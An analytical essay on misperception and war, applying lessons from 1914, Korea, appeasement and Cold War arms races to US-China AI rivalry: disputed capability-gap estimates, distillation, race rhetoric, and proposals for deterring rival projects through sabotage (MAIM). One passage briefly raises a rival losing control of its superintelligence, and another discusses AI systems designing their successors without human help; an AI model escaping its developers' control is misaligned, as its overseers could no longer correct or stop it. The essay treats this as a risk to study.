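Reiter's rule excludes preventive attacks and wars in which fear of an attack was only a secondary motive. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted pre-emptive and preventive wars together and estimated that they made up 29% of the 79 wars, or 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. He identified them mainly by whether a state content with the existing order had attacked one that wanted to change it. This test is crude, because ambitious states can also attack out of fear. But if the estimate is roughly right, fear of the future has moved attackers far more often than fear of an imminent attack.

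In *Striking First* (2003), the political scientist Richard Betts suggests that the difference arises because a government is rarely sure whether its rival's preparations are aggressive or only precautions, and so hesitates to strike. Of Reiter's three cases, Betts thinks only the Israeli attack was clearly right. China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached the Yalu, but Betts considers it almost certain that they would not have. He also blames the disaster of 1914 partly on mistaken hopes of a short, successful war. Preemptive wars may therefore be rare but prone to error. One of the three killed millions of people, so preemptive wars' share of all wars is a poor measure of how much they matter.

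### Mistaken beliefs behind deliberate wars

Blainey doubted that wars were accidental, but he also thought that they often began with excessive optimism about victory. These views are compatible, because a government can deliberately choose to fight when it overestimates its chances of winning.

Levy separated mistakes about an adversary from mistakes about third states, and mistakes about capabilities from mistakes about intentions. These mistakes can cause war in different ways. A government that underrates its enemy's strength may attack too confidently, while one that underrates its enemy's hostility may fail to prepare for an attack or deter it. One that overrates its enemy's hostility may start a spiral. Germany's hope in 1914 that Britain would stay neutral was a mistake about a third state. Jervis pointed out that countries outside the initial fighting did much to decide both world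 wars, and that the original combatants had paid them too little attention.

Aggressors make such mistakes too. Betts argues that North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990 attacked their neighbours when the United States had failed to deter them. Six months before the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave a speech that left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter in Asia. In 1990 the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States had no position on Iraq's dispute with Kuwait. The United States then fought both invaders. Both attacks were malicious, but the attackers probably misjudged how Washington would respond.

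Counting how often attackers lose is one way to estimate how common such errors are. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, and treat defeat as a sign of miscalculation. Attackers won 55% of the 79 wars they studied, but only about eight (33%) of the 23 since 1945. If each of those 23 attackers had a 60% chance of winning, eight or fewer would win only about one time in 80. If each had a 50% chance, that would happen about one time in ten.

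However, attackers may know that their odds are poor, as Japan did in 1904. Lindley found that the states he classed as preemptive or preventive attackers had, on average, less than half the power of their targets. A state that expects its position to get worse may accept a small chance of victory. Win rates suggest that miscalculation has been common since 1945, but they overstate it if many attackers knowingly accepted poor odds.

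Even a clear mistake may not have caused the war that followed it. Jervis describes a dispute between two historians about the Seven Years' War, which grew out of skirmishes between Britain and France in North America in the 1750s. Patrice Higonnet thought that neither government wanted the war and that each magnified a trivial quarrel by reacting to the other. Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start, and that the first clashes were small because each side underestimated the other's willingness to fight and expected to win with little fighting. If Blainey is right, correcting that mistake might have led to a larger war sooner, or to a settlement if one side had decided that North America was not worth such a war.

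### When the charitable reading was the mistake

British policy towards Hitler made the opposite mistake from a spiral. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the 1919 peace treaty had closed to them, and Britain and France did not use force. Betts calls fighting then the best example imaginable of a preventive war that should have been fought, though he notes that German power and grievances would have outlasted the Nazis. At the time, nobody considered another war inevitable, and the Rhineland was German territory.

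British leaders had another reason for holding back besides misreading Hitler. Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses in a later commentary on preventive war, thinks they feared that using force would deepen German resentment and lead to a worse war later. They were applying the spiral model to a state that reassurance could not satisfy.

In September 1938, after first meeting Hitler, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Later that month, at Munich, Chamberlain agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler occupied Prague six months later. Some historians and political scientists, including Levy in work with Norrin Ripsman, think British leaders had fewer illusions about Hitler and were buying time to rearm. Chamberlain's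 letter suggests that he also trusted Hitler.

People in the 1930s greatly overestimated what bombing could do, so a war in 1938 looked even more terrible than it would have been. This fear of German strength, together with too kind a view of Hitler's intentions, made concessions attractive to Britain. An exaggerated threat can lead a government to give way as well as to build more weapons.

Jervis thinks the critics of appeasement were also partly wrong, because they failed to see that Hitler could not be stopped without a war. The blunder of appeasement gave Germany time and territory, so Britain and France fought later and on worse terms.

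### What a list of wars leaves out

A list of wars leaves out the near misses of the Cold War. Lindley's databases contain about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used military force, compared with 79 major wars. Studying those wars can show that accidents rarely caused them, but not how many of the other disputes ended peacefully only because of luck.

The same gap can also make misperception look too important. If leaders misread their rivals in 80% of the crises that end in war, but also in 80% of those that end in peace, the errors may make no difference. Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns that analysts who study only the times states fight will misjudge their rivals. Jervis similarly complained that scholars in his field know little about how accurately friendly states see each other. One historian he cites says the British government greatly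 exaggerated Russia's ambitions during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s. The two countries came close to war in 1878 but did not fight.

Crises between nuclear-armed states are too few to settle the matter. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig counted 20 between 1945 and 2001, and none led to nuclear war. If each had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, the chance of all 20 ending without one would still have been about 36%. Lin-Greenberg's examples of restraint are encouraging, but they don't show whether the risk is 5% or close to zero.

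### Races and wars judged separately

Researchers have also tested whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers and found that 23 of the 28 preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. But he counted many pairs of enemies in the two world wars as separate cases. In 1983 Paul Diehl used different rules and found that only a quarter of disputes preceded by a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his sample followed no mutual build-up. An arms race may raise the risk of war, but most arms races do not lead to one.

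There is therefore a stronger case that mistakes sped up arms races than that they caused them. Britain in 1909 and the United States during the missile gap relied on forecasts of their rival's forces that were far too high, and probably built faster as a result. But Germany really was challenging Britain, and the Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force. Accurate figures would have made these races slower and cheaper, but probably would not have ended them.

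There is very little evidence that states fight wars without anyone deciding to, and much more that they choose war deliberately but on the basis of false beliefs, especially about how hard the enemy would fight and who would join it. Correct beliefs might well have kept China and the United States from fighting in Korea, but they would not have prevented war with Hitler, and historians still disagree about 1914.

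## What the United States and China know about each other's AI

Spy satellites eventually showed how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had, but the United States and China have no comparable way to measure each other's AI. Estimates made in 2026 put China anywhere from a couple of weeks to nine months behind. Each government also has to guess what the other wants AI for.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

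Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting". Cameras can find a missile on its launcher, but an AI model is a file, and nobody can tell how capable it is without running it on many tasks.

Outsiders cannot run a model that its developer holds back, and leaving such models out can greatly change an estimate of the gap between US and Chinese AI. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives an example. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 from the American company Anthropic, and scored slightly higher on one index. Comparing these two models suggests a gap of less than two months, but Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February. Counting Mythos, the commenter put the gap at about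 six months.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, also become less useful as models improve. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both scored 96% on one set of mathematics competition problems, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. Private tests are harder to game because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

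Computing power is easier to estimate, because it depends on chips and large buildings, but it is only a partial guide to AI capability. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that the United States had about seven times China's computing capacity, but put its lead in AI at a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, scores both DeepSeek's R1 and the American model Grok 3 at about 139. The two models came out within months of each other in 2025, but by Epoch's estimates, Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much computing power to train as R1. Better algorithms, which satellite images can't show, may explain part of the difference.

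Chip counts can also miss computing power that a country rents abroad. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents. Reporters found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services.

The United States probably knows more about China's finished models than China knows about American ones. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their best models, so the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can download a model and run it on its own servers. Most leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can send questions to the released ones but cannot inspect their weights, and they have no access to unreleased ones. Neither country can easily see what the other's laboratories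 are training now.

### How far behind is China?

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It analyzed results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models with a statistical method from educational testing, which assigns each model one ability score and each question one difficulty score. The chance of a correct answer depends on the ability minus the difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, similar to an OpenAI model from eight months earlier, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

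The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek's model solves an easier task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time, so the same gap in ability produces a difference of less than five points.

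This makes percentage gaps difficult to interpret. In April, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, put the gap at about 9% in May and at 6% soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The April and May figures differ by a factor of three, although the models cannot have changed that much in a month.

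China Daily, a state newspaper, also quoted Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhang put the gap at two to three months, roughly one generation of models, but gave no calculation to support this judgment.

Two further estimates from the summer of 2026 fall between Zhang's and CAISI's. CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that a Chinese model released in June was about as capable as an American one from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking skills and found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the open models it named are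 Chinese.

| Estimate | Date | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | Since 2023 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| **CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro** | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 months |
| **CAISI, GLM-5.2** | July 2026 | Similar method | About 6 months |
| **UK AISI, in Clark** | July 2026 | 70 tests of hacking skills | 4–7 months |
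| **Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily** | October 2026 | Expert judgment | 2–3 months |
| **Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency** | November 2026 | Author's judgment | 6–9 months |

Developers tend to report smaller gaps than outside testers. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation before seeing the results. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. Small choices in how a test is run can still change the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, a larger difference than the gap Stanford reported between the two countries.

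If China was eight months behind in April 2026, a Chinese model should have matched GPT-5.5 around the end of the year. But the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above GPT-5.5 and behind only two newer American models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By that ranking, the eight-month estimate was much too long. The article's headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

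*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). China may therefore be weeks behind at some tasks and many months behind at others, and a government worried about cyberattacks should care more about the longer lag.

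### DeepSeek and the dispute over copying

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had reportedly trained for less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia, the American company that makes most advanced AI chips, lost about $589 billion in market value in a single day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in all, and that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before. The Washington Times (2025) reported that R1 had caught many national security officials and researchers off guard.

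Zhang said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's figures show a gap of no more than 14 months at any time since 2023. If Epoch is right, people had been overestimating China's lag for some time before DeepSeek's R1 exposed the mistake. This was the opposite of the missile gap, because people had underestimated a rival, but the sudden correction still caused alarm.

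Some of the alarm at the time was excessive. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, it found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. Yet Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* reports that Kimi K3 surprised many in Washington again in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 was announced, reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the United States was six to 12 months ahead.

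American officials partly attribute the narrowing gap to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI restrict distillation in their terms of service, but it is common and not in itself illegal.

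Accounts differ on how much of China's AI progress is due to distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

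In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire described companies sending a model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries, which could let them skip much of the expensive work of training at almost no cost. McGuire added that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. That suggests its training data included text written by Claude, but such text is all over the internet, so this doesn't show how much Moonshot copied deliberately. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on Western models' outputs, though they say Claude largely wrote that part of their article.

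Another clue is that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be due to distillation, presumably because a copied model does best at what it has seen the original do. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into training the model to hack.

A company that relies mostly on distillation, or copying from American models, can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to overtake. It would also slow down if American companies blocked its queries, while a company with good methods of its own might keep going. If American officials overestimate how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, they may be surprised a third time.

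### What outsiders with access can publish

In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

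A Chinese official can read METR's conclusion but has to take much of it on trust. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, as Japan's was before it attacked Russia in 1904. But a company that wanted to hide weak results could give the same reason, so a suspicious reader can learn very little from the redactions.

METR's finding also makes any estimate of the gap in months harder to interpret. If American models in general were now improving twice as fast, an eight-month lead would represent as much progress as a 16-month lead used to. China could be falling further behind in ability even if its lag in months stayed the same. But METR studied only one company, so its finding may not apply to the others.

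### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original project began out of fear that Germany was building a bomb, and the case for a new one depends just as much on whether China is trying to win a race to AGI.

Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of such a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they also cite an October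 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so this may be changing.

China's published plans mostly concern the use of AI throughout the economy. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Their New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and more recent "AI Plus" initiative are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research, education and government services. But the 2017 plan also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chan noted that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. A country can seek leadership in AI and military advantage from it without racing to superintelligence.

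Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, think complacency is the greater danger. They describe China as a power that wants a different world order and is planning to invade Taiwan. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg think China supports such rules because it intends to break them while the United States obeys, and because slowing everyone down helps the country that is behind. They recommend that the United States deny China advanced technology and develop AI as fast as possible.

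The two papers disagree less about the facts than it seems. Dodge and Hochberg mainly present evidence about China's aims in world politics and its record on trade agreements, but they offer little evidence that its government is pursuing superintelligence in particular. Rendall and colleagues' evidence is about superintelligence and would be compatible with an ambitious China. They also doubt that the United States is racing consistently, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

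The main disagreement is over how to interpret China's behaviour, such as its companies' release of open models. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China is racing at 30%. The analyst thinks Chinese companies would publish their best models with probability 0.3 if the country were racing, because publication helps rivals, and 0.9 if it weren't. Seeing them publish lowers the analyst's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5%. But Dodge and Hochberg think Chinese companies publish their models in a way that damages the economics of American companies, which a racing state might also want. If publication is equally likely whether or not China is racing, the estimate stays at 30%.

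Misjudging whether China is racing is risky in either direction. If China is not racing, an American sprint could persuade it to start, as Rendall and colleagues fear. If China is racing in secret, American restraint would give it time to catch up.

### How Beijing reads American policy

Chinese analysts face the same problem with American intentions. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) traces how American officials first described AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and then as a national security priority. Xiao adds that many in China regard the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive club of rules and alliances, and so as another way to contain China.

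Dodge and Hochberg, who take a hawkish American view, find complacency in some of the same documents that can look like containment from Beijing. They complain that the American AI Action Plan mentions China only twice and lacks a geopolitical perspective, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy wrongly presents a decent peace with China as possible.

Export controls on chips are the hardest American policy for China to ignore. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces them to AI safety researchers who wanted to limit dangerous uses of AI by controlling computing power, and to officials who wanted to exploit "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily make itself. He thinks a general worry about misuse turned into a policy aimed at China in about 2021 and 2022. The first sweeping controls followed in October 2022.

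In April 2025 the United States also banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. American officials could defend each step as a way to keep dangerous technology from a rival. Chinese officials may see a limit that changes after a company has complied with it as an attempt to stop Chinese AI altogether. China responded by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, which American officials could in turn take as proof of hostility. The United States later reversed course on some chips, which may reassure China or may only make the policy seem unpredictable.

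American talk of winning adds to the suspicion. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages officials to see even precautions as offensive moves.

Each country may also misread how the other approaches trust. Xiao writes that Western governments expect trust to grow out of rules and transparency, whereas Chinese officials more often want to establish trust first. Chinese officials may therefore see an American proposal to exchange sensitive information as a trap, and American officials may take a refusal as a sign that China has something to hide.

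### Who gains from race claims

Technology companies can use the fear of China to argue against regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the investor David Sacks used the model to argue for "permissionless innovation", while chief executives said they could not slow down because China would catch up. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, though they think some people in the industry sincerely believe what they say.

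Different estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI suit different policies. A narrow gap supports the case against regulation, while the case for export controls is stronger if China is behind because it lacks chips. In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities but that it might become a closer competitor with far more computing power. He may well be right, but his claim also supports the export controls that Anthropic favors.

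Chinese companies gain from looking strong, since good benchmark results help attract investors. Z.ai was worth about $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. Government agencies that monitor Chinese AI or enforce export controls can ask for more money if China is a serious threat, as the US Air Force could during the missile gap. Critics of the race who want AI development to slow down have a reason to doubt that China is racing.

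None of these motives makes a claim false, so it is more useful to ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Someone who says that China is three months behind should be able to name a private test and a date by which a Chinese model will match today's best American one on that test. Someone who says that China is racing to superintelligence should expect its companies to stop publishing their best models, and its government to concentrate chips and leading researchers in a few secret projects. If this happens within a couple of years, the view of Rendall and colleagues should lose support, and otherwise the claim about a race should. The argument that China backs AI rules only so that it can cheat is harder to test, because its supporters could also treat a Chinese refusal to negotiate as a sign of bad intentions.

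### How exposed the rivalry is to error

Both governments can see each other's released models fairly well, but not the models in training or the plans behind them. Their largest mistakes are therefore likely to be about the future, as they were when the United States forecast Soviet bomber and missile forces in the 1950s.

Testers can check a new model quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and its first results on Kimi K3 after one week. But headlines about a lost lead appeared within a day. Large decisions about spending and export controls usually take longer than the tests, so governments have time to wait for the results. They have less time than the analysts of the bomber gap did, because a model's place in the rankings may last only a few months.

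It can also be hard to tell what is deliberate. If many accounts query an American model, they might belong to ordinary customers, a company copying the model for profit or a state operation. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a rival may mistake a technical failure for a coordinated attack. Xiao adds that AI systems work so fast that officials may have little time to check which it was.

The value of acting first depends on whether a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage, which nobody can yet judge with confidence. Some Americans speak as if it will. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch predicted that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. Triolo thinks a country's belief that its rival is ahead could matter more than who is actually ahead. If Beijing believed that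 American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered, even if AGI was still years away.

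## Sabotage, preventive attack and accidents mistaken for them

If China moved against Taiwan to keep American companies from building AGI, that would be a preventive attack. Fear of the other's AGI could also lead either country to sabotage its rival's data centres. Leaders in either country would have to believe three things, any of which could be wrong: that the rival was close to a decisive strategic advantage, that it would use the advantage against them, and that an attack would stop it.

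Small errors can combine into a large one. Suppose a state's leaders rate the harm of being dominated by a rival at 100 points. They estimate a 50% chance that the rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that it would then dominate them, and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent this. An attack would then prevent an expected 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 points of harm, so they attack if they expect retaliation to do 15 points of harm. If the correct figures were 40%, 70% and 40%, an attack would prevent only about 11 points of harm, and the leaders should have waited.

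An attacker may lose far less from a covert cyberattack than from a missile strike. If the cyberattack worked equally well and the attacker lost 5 points, it would be worth making even on the correct figures. States could therefore sabotage each other's AI without any blunder, as they do in Root's single-round game. The attacker loses more from an open attack, so that attack is more likely to depend on a mistaken belief.

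### What leaders would have to believe

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that AI could give one great power a decisive advantage over another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war was discussed earlier, argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. The policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even a clever attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

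*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) takes the opposite view, that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If Fearon is right but a leader believes Hendrycks and Khoja, that leader might attack a nuclear-armed country to prevent a danger that does not exist. Karl Mueller of RAND warns of this in the same collection, arguing that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do.

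Leaders also have to guess what the rival would do with its advantage. Delaney points out that a state able to defeat everyone might still suffer losses in doing so. A confrontation with China could divert American resources from rapid economic growth, sacrifice trade and put some cities at risk. The United States could promise restraint, perhaps by training its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government. But nobody could enforce that promise, which makes this an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival might lose control of its superintelligence, so other countries would have reason to fear it even if they knew the rival meant them no harm.

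The last belief, that an attack would work, divides the experts most sharply. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easy to disrupt because it depends on a few huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, on fragile chip supply chains, and on companies with lax security. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and thinks neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons.

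They may partly be talking about different goals. Delaney counts an attack as effective if it delays the rival by at least six months, which would not require hitting every target. But leaders who expect to end a rival's programme and gain only six months have made a serious mistake, because the rival will resume work with a new grievance and better defences.

### Who would attack, and when

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three ways fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war. They judged war to be unlikely, but found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent someone else's.

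A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would expect its attack to succeed and the retaliation to be weak, whereas a state without it would be attacking a stronger enemy. Much of the debate, including Delaney's essay, is about a possible Chinese attack on an American project. If this finding is right, a possible attack by the leading country, currently the United States, deserves at least as much attention.

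RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its list of factors: the expected shift in power, how well force would work, what the attacker would lose by using it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is greater if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and greatest if they also expect these to come quickly and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

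Clark sees a dilemma in telling officials how powerful AI may become, because it informs them but may also make them readier to use force. The dilemma is real, though milder if officials also hear the reasons for doubt, such as Fearon's case about nuclear weapons. Companies add to the problem when their chief executives tell investors that superintelligence is close, because foreign intelligence agencies hear it too, much as the Americans heard Khrushchev's boasts about mass-produced missiles.

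Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Teams playing governments sometimes took military action when they thought they were falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had been growing. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so the game is poor evidence of how often real leaders would do it, but it suggests that people think of attacking the leader without much prompting.

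### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that no great power would wait while a rival turned a lead in AI into dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and do so if necessary. The sabotage might escalate from covert interference in a training run to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would have little reason to bid for dominance if they expected their rivals to wreck the attempt.

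The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr thinks this reverses the Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, while MAIM makes the threat of one permanent.

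Hendrycks and his co-authors meant partly to describe what states will do anyway and partly to make it safer. They suggested that rivals discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and agree on a graduated series of responses, so that a small step gives warning before a large one. They wanted data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also wanted rivals to watch each other's projects closely and eventually to verify what was happening inside them.

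Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts. He gives a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which amounts to two dangerous confrontations for every three successes. These probabilities are one researcher's rough judgments.

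A misreading could cause that confrontation. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so American officials might mistake a serious threat for another bluff. German leaders discounted Russia's warning in July 1914 for a similar reason.

### Can anyone see the trigger?

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways it could misjudge this. The first is a false positive, in which the state sees a threat that isn't there. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging towards superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The second is a false negative, in which American spies might miss a powerful new model design and China would reach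 superintelligence unopposed.

Arnold gives several reasons to expect both errors. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials partly for this reason. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Rivals also have a reason to hide or understate their progress, since a project that looks unimpressive is less likely to attract sabotage.

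More spying is not a simple solution, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the work too, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival believes superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would create these dangers with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who write as if the race would be calm without MAIM, but it does not show that adding an explicit threat helps. A government that has publicly threatened to sabotage any bid for dominance will find it harder to ignore ambiguous evidence, because doing nothing would make its threat less credible.

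They also defend the trigger itself, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, but companies can move gradually from one to the other. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, probably due mostly to AI help, falls somewhere between the two. A foreign agency would have to judge how much the humans in a rival's laboratory still contribute, which the laboratory itself may find hard to measure.

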